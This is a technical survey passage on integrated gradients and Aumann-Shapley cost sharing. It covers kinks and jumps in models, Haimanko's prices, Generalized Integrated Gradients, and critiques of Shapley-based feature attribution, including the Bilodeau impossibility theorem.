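Max pooling can produce exact ties along a whole path. In a patch of uniform colour, a filter gives the same value at neighbouring positions. With a black baseline, the patch stays uniform all along the straight line, so these values stay tied and the program has to choose one as the maximum. Many recent networks use activation functions without kinks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures, and of the six image networks it tests, only ResNet101 and parts of MobileNetV4 use ReLU.

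That paper also smooths the ReLU networks in its analysis, but smooths the function instead of the program. It replaces $F(x)$ with a weighted average of $F$ over a neighbourhood of $x$ of small width $\sigma$. The result is infinitely differentiable and no steeper than $F$, although its gradient can change at a rate of order $1/\sigma$. Because the average uses only the values of $F$, two programs that compute the same function give the same attributions. With a round neighbourhood, the first three rows of the table would all be $(\frac12,\frac12)$ and the last two would be $(1,0)$.

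### What the theorems for ReLU networks cover

Lundstrom and colleagues extended their repaired version of Proposition 2 to networks built from analytic layers and ReLU or max. They show that such a network divides the box between baseline and input into an open region, where the network is analytic, and a boundary of zero volume. A method that meets the same axioms uses the same mixture of monotone paths on a ReLU network as on smooth models, provided that the method is defined on that network and almost every path in the mixture meets the boundary only in a null set.

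The term "null set" must be defined carefully, because every path has zero volume, and so does its overlap with the boundary. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later made the condition precise by measuring time. The path may cross the boundary, even infinitely often, but the total time it spends there must be zero.

They also proved that softplus gives the right limit under a similar condition. Let $F_\alpha$ be the network with every ReLU replaced by $s_\alpha$. There is an open region, filling all but a zero volume of the input space, where the gradients of $F_\alpha$ converge to those of $F$. If the straight line spends almost all its time in this region, then

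$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \mathrm{IG}(x,x',F_\alpha) = \mathrm{IG}(x,x',F) .$$

Both results exclude the maximum on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, which lies entirely on the kink. The softplus attributions still have a limit there, but IG is undefined. The last row of the table shows that the region in the softplus theorem depends on the program. That program computes $x_1$, which is smooth everywhere, but the gradients of its softplus version do not converge to $(1,0)$ on the diagonal, so the region must exclude the diagonal.

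Near a tie, IG is defined but unstable. For the maximum with baseline $(0,0)$, the input $(1, 0.99)$ gives attributions of $(1, 0)$, and $(0.99, 1)$ gives $(0, 1)$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can fail to be Lipschitz in the input when a network uses ReLU or max, and in this example it even jumps. They also give a bound for smoother models. If $|\partial F/\partial x_i| \le M$, the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and input $i$ has a range of width $w$, then the attribution to $x_i$ changes at a rate of at most $M + wL/2$.

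### Kinks in cost functions

In economics, Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) considered the same example in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*. They took the smallest $y$ that is at least $x_1$ and at least $x_2$, which could be the size of a reservoir that two towns use in different seasons, so that it only has to hold the larger demand. They noted that the Aumann-Shapley formula does not apply when the towns want one unit each.

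They then showed that transport costs never cause this problem. Suppose several depots with limited stocks supply several destinations as cheaply as possible. The cost is piecewise linear, and its kinks lie on planes of the form

$$\lambda_1x_1 + \dots + \lambda_mx_m = \beta, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are not all zero. Along the line from zero to positive demands, the left-hand side rises steadily, so the line crosses each plane at most once. The kink in the maximum lies on $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, whose coefficients have opposite signs, so a line can run along it.

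Samet and colleagues proved that, for functions with kinks of this kind, Aumann-Shapley prices are again the only ones that satisfy the five axioms for smooth costs. They place each cost function between two polynomials, and positivity then implies that its prices lie between those of the polynomials. The polynomials' derivatives differ substantially only near the kinks, and very little of the line is near them, so the upper and lower prices converge.

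Their worked example has two depots with 20 units each and two destinations that want 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the first depot costs 10 to destination 1 and 15 to destination 2. From the second depot it costs 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan serves destination 2 from the first depot and destination 1 from the second, for a total of 20,300. If each destination paid for its own shipments, destination 1 would pay 1,000 per unit and destination 2 would pay 15, even though destination 1 is cheaper to reach from both depots.

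As both demands scale up from zero, the first depot can supply everyone for the first half, at marginal costs of 10 and 15. After that, an extra unit for destination 1 comes from the second depot and costs 1,000. An extra unit for destination 2 comes from the first depot for 15, but it forces a unit for destination 1 to come from the second depot, which adds 990, for a total of 1,005. The average marginal costs over the two halves are 505 and 510, which cover the total cost exactly and make the nearer destination slightly cheaper.

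Haimanko covered the case where the line runs along a kink. He kept the five axioms and proved that exactly one price mechanism satisfies them on each of two classes of cost functions. The first class contains convex Lipschitz functions whose marginal costs do not fall as all outputs grow in proportion. The second contains continuous, non-decreasing, piecewise linear functions. The reservoir's cost function belongs to both classes.

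The mechanism steps slightly off the line in a random direction and uses the marginal costs it finds there. Let $X_1, \dots, X_m$ be independent random numbers with the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, and let $x * X = (x_1X_1, \dots, x_mX_m)$. Write $dF(z,y)$ for the rate at which $F$ changes when we leave the point $z$ in the direction $y$, and $dF(z,y,e_i)$ for the rate at which this changes as we turn $y$ towards good $i$. The price is

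$$p_i(F,x) = E\left[\int_0^1 dF(tx,\; x*X,\; e_i)\, dt\right] .$$

For a piecewise linear cost, $dF(tx, x*X, e_i)$ is the marginal cost of good $i$ in the linear piece we enter by moving from $tx$ in the direction $x*X$. Where $F$ is differentiable, every direction gives the ordinary partial derivative, so the formula reduces to Aumann-Shapley prices. For the reservoir with demands $(1,1)$, half the directions lead to the side where $x_1$ is larger and half to the other side, so each town pays $\frac12$.

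The consistency axiom explains the use of the Cauchy distribution. Suppose one town wants 2 units in spring, another wants 2 units in summer, and two villages want 1 unit each in autumn, so the cost is $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3+x_4)$. The cost depends only on the villages' combined demand, so the axiom requires their price per unit to be the same as for a single customer with a demand of 2. The three seasons are then interchangeable, and everyone's price is $\frac13$ per unit. In the formula, the villages' price is the probability that $X_3 + X_4$ exceeds both $2X_1$ and $2X_2$. This probability is $\frac13$ because the sum of two independent standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as twice one of them. With normal variables, the sum would be less spread out than $2X_1$, and the villages' price would fall to about 0.304 only because they are treated as two customers instead of one.

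None of the papers discussed here applies Haimanko's formula to networks, but the formula could define IG for every network made of linear and ReLU layers. Such a network is piecewise linear, and we can turn it into a cost function and back as in the proof of the repaired Proposition 2. A program can approximate the resulting attributions by averaging gradients at the points $x' + t\Delta + \varepsilon\,\Delta*X$ for a very small $\varepsilon$. These points almost never lie on a kink, so the way the program treats ReLU at zero no longer matters. All five rows of the table get the correct attributions for their functions, $(\frac12,\frac12)$ for the maximum and $(1,0)$ for $x_1$.

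### Fixed costs

A fixed cost is a jump at zero. If a firm pays $C$ as soon as it produces anything, the derivatives at positive outputs do not include $C$, so Aumann-Shapley prices do not recover it. No pricing rule satisfies all five axioms once fixed costs are allowed. Mirman and colleagues show this with the cost $x_1 + x_2 + C$ and one unit of each good. Consistency requires the two goods to have the same price, which is $1 + C/2$. But additivity lets us split the cost into $x_1$ and $x_2 + C$, which gives prices of 1 and $1 + C$.

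They keep consistency and weaken additivity. When the variable cost is a sum of several components, the new axiom requires only that there be some way to divide $C$ among the components so that their prices add up. A second axiom says that a component with a larger variable cost must bear at least as much of $C$. The part of $C$ that goes with a component then has to be additive and non-decreasing in that component's cost, which makes it proportional. The only mechanism that satisfies the revised axioms multiplies every Aumann-Shapley price by the same factor:

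$$p_i(F + C, x) = \left(1 + \frac{C}{F(x)}\right)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(tx)\,dt .$$

The 2-metre tunnel has a variable cost of 2, so adding a fixed cost of 3 multiplies the shares of $\frac43$ and $\frac23$ by 2.5, giving $\frac{10}{3}$ and $\frac53$.

The choice of cost function can determine whether there is a fixed cost to divide. In an example from Mirman and colleagues, a firm can make two goods at a cost of $3x_1 + 2x_2$, or with a different technology at $x_1 + x_2 + 9$. For six units of each good, it chooses the second and pays 21. For this technology alone, the rule for fixed costs gives a price of 1.75 per unit for both goods. In the long run, the firm can choose either technology, so its cost function is the smaller of the two expressions. The first technology is cheaper below half of this scale, so the long-run function has no fixed cost and has a kink halfway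 along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(6,6)$. Its Aumann-Shapley prices average the marginal costs $(3,2)$ and $(1,1)$, giving 2 and 1.5. Mirman and colleagues recommend the long-run prices where they apply, and the rule for fixed costs when the firm is stuck with a technology that does not suit its output or when even the long-run cost has a fixed part.

Networks do not have this problem, because the change from the baseline includes no constant term. Problems do arise when a model jumps somewhere between the baseline and the input.

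### Models with jumps

The output of a decision tree is constant except where an input crosses a threshold. Its derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and a path integral attributes nothing to any input. When a model mixes trees with smooth parts, the integral misses only some of the change in output, which is harder to notice. Let $F$ be $x_2$ if $x_1 > \frac12$ and 0 otherwise, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output rises by 1, but integrating the derivatives along the straight line accounts for only $\frac12$, all of it attributed to $x_2$.

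*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extended IG to such models for use in lending. Lenders in the United States must explain each decision a model makes, and they often combine trees with neural networks. If the combination is a plain sum, one can attribute each part separately and add the results. This fails when the lender passes the total through a nonlinear function, for example to turn scores into ranks.

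Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) integrates derivatives along the straight line wherever the model is smooth. When the line crosses a threshold for a single input, GIG attributes the whole jump to that input. This is because we can replace the jump with a steep ramp that depends only on that input, and IG attributes the ramp's whole rise to it however steep the ramp is. In the example, the output jumps from 0 to $\frac12$ when $x_1$ passes $\frac12$, so GIG attributes $\frac12$ to each input and accounts for the full change.

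If the line crosses the thresholds of $k$ inputs at the same point, the thresholds meet there at a corner surrounded by $2^k$ cells. GIG treats each of these inputs as a player that is either before or past its threshold, and uses the Shapley value to divide the jump among them. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, interpret this division as an average over tiny paths around the corner, each crossing one threshold at a time.

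For example, a decision tree might approve a loan if the applicant earns more than $40,000 and has worked for more than a certain number of years. The baseline applicant earns $20,000 and has never worked, and the actual applicant earns $60,000 and has worked for four years.

| Years required | Which threshold the line crosses first | Attribution to income | Attribution to years in work |
|---|---|---|---|
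| more than 1 | years | 1 | 0 |
| more than 2 | both together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| more than 3 | income | 0 | 1 |

The applicant needs both conditions in every case, and the Shapley-Shubik rule always gives each condition $\frac12$. GIG attributes the approval to whichever condition is satisfied last along the line, so a small change in one threshold can reverse the explanation without changing either applicant's result.

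Ward and colleagues say that GIG still gives Shapley values when a tree represents a game in which players join or stay out. This is true if every input is 0 or 1 and every threshold is $\frac12$, because the line from all zeros to all ones then crosses all the thresholds together. Moving one threshold to 0.4 doesn't change the tree's output for any input of zeros and ones, but it can change the GIG attributions. Their algorithm, which walks down each tree and lists the thresholds in the order the line meets them, also does not handle corners. They suggest sampling to handle the exponentially many cells.

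The two fields handle jumps differently. Applied to a fixed cost $C$ at zero, where all goods leave zero together, the rule for corners would split $C$ equally among the goods. This would keep additivity but give up consistency, since relabelling goods would change their prices. Mirman and colleagues instead gave up additivity to keep consistency.

Merrill and colleagues claim that GIG is the only method that satisfies an extended list of axioms, but the list contradicts itself as written. Its symmetry axiom requires equal attributions for any two inputs that the function treats alike, even if they start or end at different values. For $x_1 + x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,2)$, completeness, linearity and dummy require attributions of 1 and 2, but symmetry and completeness require 1.5 each. Restricting the symmetry axiom to inputs that share both start and end values removes the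 contradiction. The list also requires attributions to depend only on the model's values near the chosen path, so the result assumes the straight-line path. For the smooth part of the model, the paper relies on Aumann and Shapley, whose uniqueness proof uses a positivity axiom that the list omits.

The theorem covers only thresholds on single inputs. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not extend to slanted boundaries, such as that of the alarm triggered by the sum of two sensor readings. They suggest assigning the jump along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For the alarm, that direction is $(1,1)$, which suggests equal shares. However, replacing the jump with ramps that depend only on the sum gives shares proportional to the readings, because IG multiplies each input's gradient by the distance that input has moved. Other sequences of smooth approximations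 give other divisions.

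## Do fairness axioms justify explanations of predictions?

The uniqueness theorems identify the only division of a total that satisfies certain axioms. Using them to defend integrated gradients (IG) as an explanation of a prediction takes a longer argument:

1. Explaining a prediction means dividing the change in the model's output among its inputs.
2. The division should satisfy the axioms.
3. Only IG satisfies them.
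4. So IG's attributions explain the prediction.

The repaired theorems prove the third step for several lists of axioms, but the first two steps are not mathematical claims. Economists can take the first step for granted because somebody has to pay for a shared facility, whereas a prediction creates no bill to divide. The second step needs a reason for each axiom, and many of the economists' reasons concern people who pay, complain and respond to incentives.

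### Which reasons carry over

If cost shares don't add up to the cost, someone has to make up the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues instead use completeness to check that the attributions are comprehensive. They think this matters when people use a model's score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium from someone's credit record, and not just to pick the most likely label. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that completeness lets us interpret each attribution as the amount by which that input raised or lowered the output.

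Both reasons assume that every part of the change belongs to a single input. When both inputs of $x_1x_2$ go from 0 to 1, neither has any effect without the other, so an explanation could report a joint effect of 1. Two agents sharing a bill can't do that, because they have to decide how much each pays. Someone who only wants to understand the model doesn't need to divide the effect, and splitting it in half hides the interaction, since $(x_1+x_2)/2$ gets the same attributions without having one.

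Linearity lets a firm keep separate accounts for separate facilities. The closest counterpart in machine learning is a model that averages the outputs of several others, and it seems reasonable to average their attributions in the same way. But most networks have no such parts that anyone wants to explain separately. Even when a model does add up parts, linearity doesn't help if a nonlinear step follows, as in the lending models.

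Inputs such as pixels do not respond to incentives, so incentive-based reasons for adopting cost-sharing axioms do not apply to them. Under Young's monotonicity principle, a manager who cuts costs does not face a higher charge, and No Merging or Splitting stops customers from gaining by posing as a single customer.

The dummy axiom carries over to predictions because it concerns accuracy as much as fairness. Attributing part of a prediction to an input that the model ignores misdescribes the model. Non-decreasing positivity (NDP) has a similar defence, since it forbids negative attributions only when moving inputs towards their final values never lowers the output. Affine scale invariance (ASI) makes sense in both settings when the units are arbitrary. Proportionality suits interchangeable quantities, such as dollars from several investors, but few models have such inputs.

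### Why not test the methods instead?

Supporters of axioms can reply that the alternative, empirical testing, is worse. Sundararajan and colleagues considered two common tests. One alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. The altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop only for that reason. The other, much like the test of Guided IG, measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This could penalise a correct attribution. In one of their photographs, of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, some of the attribution falls on the leaf, which the network may use to recognise the butterfly.

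An axiom avoids this problem because we can prove that a method satisfies it without knowing what any particular network does. Simple functions can also serve as tests, since a method that attributes part of $F = x_1$ to $x_2$ is clearly wrong. But functions with interactions often have no agreed answer to test against, and these are the functions where we need the axioms to choose between methods.

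Lundstrom and Razaviyayn hold that axioms indicate which contexts a method suits, and that no single method is best for all of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats axioms as modelling choices that every study should report. On its account, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. These views make the second step of the argument conditional. People who already want certain properties can then use a uniqueness theorem to identify the method that has them, but the theorem gives nobody else a reason to use IG.

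### Products, duplicates and advice

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that neither the mathematics of the Shapley value nor the needs of people who want explanations justify using it to measure feature importance. The paper is about Shapley-based methods, but several of its objections also apply to integrated gradients.

They doubt that adding two games has much meaning for a model, and cite a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient". They also show why one can't simply drop it. A rule that gives nothing to inputs with no effect and splits the total equally among the rest satisfies dummy and symmetry, but for $3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a zero baseline, it attributes 2 to each input. Requiring additivity as well gives the obvious answer of 3 and 1.

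For products, they find the Shapley value as uninformative as this equal split. If the features are independent and have mean zero, each of the $d$ factors in a product gets $1/d$ of the output, regardless of the factor's size. IG with a zero baseline gives the same attributions. At the input $(100, 0.01)$, $x_1x_2$ equals 1 and each factor gets $\frac12$. Adding 0.01 to the first factor raises the product by 0.0001, whereas adding 0.01 to the second doubles it. The equal attributions therefore don't show which factor has more effect when changed by a given amount. They do describe percentage changes correctly, since raising either factor by 1 per cent raises the product by 1 per cent.

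Duplicate features raise another objection. Many of these methods define the worth of a coalition as the average prediction when we know only its features. Suppose that feature $C$ always equals feature $B$, and that the average prediction rises by 1 only when we know $A$ and at least one of $B$ and $C$. This is the glove game, so $A$ gets $\frac23$ and the two copies get $\frac16$ each. If the analyst leaves out $C$, $A$ and $B$ get $\frac12$ each. Kumar and colleagues point out that if $B$ is a sensitive characteristic and $C$ a proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model can give different results depending on whether they include $C$.

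IG works better with merging. If two inputs have the same baseline and final value, they stay equal along the straight line, so combining them into one input adds their attributions. For $x_Ax_Bx_C$ from all zeros to all ones, each input gets $\frac13$. If $B$ and $C$ are always equal in real data, we can replace $x_C$ with $x_B$. The function becomes $x_Ax_B^2$, and $B$ gets $\frac23$. But $x_Ax_B^2$ and $x_Ax_C^2$ also agree on all real data, and IG attributes $\frac23$ to $B$ in the first and nothing in the second. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because the two functions differ on inputs that never occur.

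Other methods change features independently and therefore evaluate the model on impossible cases. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the third feature is the product of the first two. The straight line from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,2,2)$ passes through $(0.5, 1, 1)$, but a real case with the same first two values would have a third value of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and co-workers, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs, so that their attributions look fair.

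The remaining objections concern what people want from an explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. When both mutations are present, this is the glove game again, and the temperature gets $\frac23$ of the credit. When only one is present, the temperature and the mutation get equal credit, although the temperature is still the only condition that every long-winged beetle shares.

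*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) use a different standard, based on the smallest sets of facts that guarantee a prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The two standards can also differ in a simple case. A lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. Half of all applicants have a high income and, independently, half have a guarantor. For an applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the income alone guarantees approval, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is $-\frac18$, because learning of it before the income lowers the chance of approval from $\frac34$ to $\frac12$. Both results are sensible, since the Shapley value measures changes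 in the expected prediction rather than which facts guarantee it.

Attributions can also mislead people who want advice. For $F = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution, the average score is 0 and a person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the attribution to $x$ is $+2$. That person may conclude that raising $x$ further would help, but the score is already at its maximum. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and co-workers in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP, a popular package for Shapley-based attributions, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

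### Questions that attributions cannot answer

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) formalised the problem with advice as a theorem. They asked what we can learn from attributions about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chances or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

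Their theorem covers every method that satisfies two conditions. The first is completeness, with the average output over a distribution of baselines in place of $F(x')$. The second, which they call linearity, restricts only models without interactions. If $F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, input $j$ must get what it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. With a single baseline, the two conditions together give input $j$ the amount $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x_j')$. Every path method gives this amount, and so does Guided IG, even though it violates linearity in the usual sense.

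Fix an input $x$, a feature $j$ and the range from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be two possible ways for the output to vary with feature $j$ over this range, and consider any test that uses only the attributions to choose between them. Its specificity is the lowest probability of choosing $g_0$ among all models that follow $g_0$, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing $g_1$ among all models that follow $g_1$. The theorem has two assumptions:

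- Feature $j$ can take values beyond both ends of the range, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling within some such wider interval but outside the range.
- The class of possible models includes all those that follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ within the range, whatever the values of the other features, and continue outside it as piecewise linear functions with two pieces.

Under these assumptions,

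$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 for both and so does just as well.

An attribution does not determine whether a model rises or falls near the input, as two models of a single input show. Let $F_0(x) = x$, and let $F_1(x)$ be $1.5x$ for $x \le 0.8$ and $2 - x$ for $x > 0.8$. Both go from 0 at the baseline 0 to 1 at the input 1, so both get an attribution of 1. But near the input, $F_0$ rises and $F_1$ falls. If a test uses only the attribution and outputs "falling" with probability $q$ when it is 1, the test is right about $F_1$ with probability $q$ and about $F_0$ with probability $1-q$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that whatever a model does near the input, one can choose its values farther away to produce any attribution.

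The gradient distinguishes these two models because it is 1 for $F_0$ and $-1$ for $F_1$. Bilodeau and colleagues go further and state that, for some small enough range, the gradient always identifies whether a differentiable model is sensitive to a feature. This claim is too strong if the same range must work for all such models, since $K(x-1)^2$ has zero gradient at $x = 1$ but, for large $K$, is steep close to that point.

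Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, so attributions could still be informative for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the models $ax^n - x$ at the input 1, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If $n = 2$ and the baselines have mean 0 and variance 0.6, the attribution and the derivative have opposite signs about 30 per cent of the time. Their proposition gives a range of 25 to 50 per cent whenever the average of $x^n$ over the baselines is between $\frac12$ and 1, but it omits a condition on the mean of the baselines. For example, with $n = 2$ and the single baseline 0.87, the signs differ only about 1 per cent of the time.

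The experiments are better evidence about ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether the output rose and how much it varied. They then tried to predict these results from the attributions. Predictions based on IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. IG generally did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero.

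*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, arguing that a linear model cannot approximate a highly nonlinear one. But the theorem does not depend on complicated models, since $F_1$ has one input and two straight pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributions for groups of features instead, which may help with correlated features but cannot help when there is only one feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once. But IG satisfies both of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem instead limits what we can infer from IG's attributions.

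A better reply is that an attribution of 1 is correct for both models, because each rises by 1 between the baseline and the input. Attributions account for that change, not for how the output would respond if the input changed further. This defends IG but rules out some uses of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. For $4x(1-x)$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the attribution is zero even though the output rises to 1 at $x = 1/2$ and is falling steeply at $x = 1$.

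For questions about nearby inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on them. Suppose the output changes by at most as much as a feature does, and we want to know whether changes of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials have at least a 92 per cent chance of detecting this. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 trials, so this approach works only for specific questions about a few features. The choice of path makes no difference to these questions, so someone who accepts every axiom in a uniqueness theorem, and therefore uses IG, can advise a loan applicant no better than someone who uses another path.

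### Is linearity to blame?

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces Bilodeau and colleagues' result, and similar results, to linearity. A linear rule assigns zero to every player in many games, and adding one of these to another game changes that game without changing any player's attribution.

One way to judge a ranking of players is to add the players in order, starting with the highest, and sum the worth of the coalition after each addition. For three or more players, the possible orders can provably be divided into at least two groups so that, for any game and any one of the groups, we can change the game to make all the best orders fall in that group without changing the Shapley values.

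They also give two games with four players in which ranking by Shapley value is best for each game but worst for their sum:

| Game | Shapley values of players 1 to 4 | Order by Shapley value | Score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5, −3.67, −0.33, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 5.25, 0.42, −2.42, −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum | 0.25, −3.25, −2.75, −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 |

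Linearity is only part of the explanation. A four-player game is described by 15 independent numbers, the worth of each non-empty coalition relative to the empty one. Any continuous rule, linear or not, that reduces them to four attributions must give many different games the same attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't require full linearity either, since it also covers Guided IG.

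Nonlinear rules may still preserve more of the information that matters for ranking. Li and colleagues approximate the original game as closely as possible with an additive game, in which a coalition's value is a constant plus a fixed amount for each of its players. They use the fitted amounts as attributions. Minimising the sum of squared errors gives the Banzhaf value, which is linear. With three or more players, replacing the squares with another power greater than 1 gives a nonlinear rule that satisfies the dummy and symmetry axioms but generally violates completeness.

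In experiments on 12 datasets, six nonlinear rules and 11 linear ones ranked the features of tree-based models. The best nonlinear rule beat the best linear one on ten datasets, by margins from 0.3 to 40 per cent. Choosing the best rule after seeing the results exaggerates such differences, but a single nonlinear rule, based on fifth powers, beat the best linear rule on eight datasets. The only nonlinear rule that kept completeness beat the best linear rule on just five, so giving up linearity while keeping completeness brought no consistent gain. The experiments did not include IG, and the score measured how well the rules ranked features, not whether their attributions accounted for a total.

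### Where there is a total to share

The axioms have more force when somebody has to bear the result. Suppose a bank holds capital equal to the standard deviation of its total profit. It has two independent lines of business with standard deviations of 3 and 4 million, so it needs 5 million rather than 7. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sizes of the two lines relative to today, the capital is

$$F(x_1,x_2) = \sqrt{9x_1^2 + 16x_2^2},$$

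and the Aumann-Shapley rule assigns 1.8 million to the first line and 3.2 million to the second.

Completeness serves its original purpose here, because the business lines together must bear the cost of all the bank's capital. If the bank calculates capital for two kinds of risk separately and adds the amounts, additivity lets it allocate each amount separately too. Managers do have incentives, so Young's principle matters, and a line should not pay less because it splits into two desks doing the same business.

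Here the attributions can also be used to answer the local question, which was not possible for networks. Doubling both business lines doubles the capital, so the derivatives are constant along the straight path from zero, and the price of 1.8 million per unit is also the marginal cost of expanding the first business line. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply because, under this scaling rule, the function cannot change direction between the baseline and the input the way $F_1$ does.

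*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann-Shapley rule to divide a total that nobody has to pay. It studies which users drive discussions on Bluesky, using 14 days of public data on 1,671,587 users. For one topic, it measures the "heat" of the discussion by $\log(1 + m_am_bm_c)$, where $m_a$, $m_b$ and $m_c$ are the averages over all users of $\log(1 + x)$, with $x$ being a user's number of followers, posts on the topic and replies received, respectively. The rule assigns 3.7 per cent of the total to the 1 per cent of users with the most followers, 19.9 per cent to the next 9 per cent and 76.4 per cent to the remaining 90 per cent.

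A sample of 100 drawn from the most visible 5 per cent of users gives shares of 11.3, 36.7 and 52.0 per cent. The authors call the two results opposite, although the users with the fewest followers have a majority in both. They prove that multiplying all the shares by one number reconciles a sample with the whole population when the measure is an average over individual users, but that this can fail for other measures. But they acknowledge that most of the discrepancy comes from how they drew the sample, and even a simple average shifts the top group's share by about 20 percentage points.

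Completeness is useful here because it allows the paper to report percentages, but the paper doesn't claim that removing a user would reduce the heat by that user's share. Integrating the paper's formula shows that each user's share of the heat is the average of the user's shares of the three sums of logarithms. An account with a million followers therefore counts only three times as much for reach as an account with 100. ASI doesn't determine whether to use logarithms or raw follower counts, but with raw counts the larger account would count 10,000 times as much, and the top group's share could be far larger.

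If a platform divided advertising revenue by these shares, both the axioms and the logarithms would matter to users. A user with ten posts could split them evenly between two accounts and raise their contribution to activity from $\log 11 \approx 2.4$ to $2\log 6 \approx 3.6$. The Aumann-Shapley rule prevents such gains when the quantities under different names add up, but here the logarithms are taken before the rule is applied.
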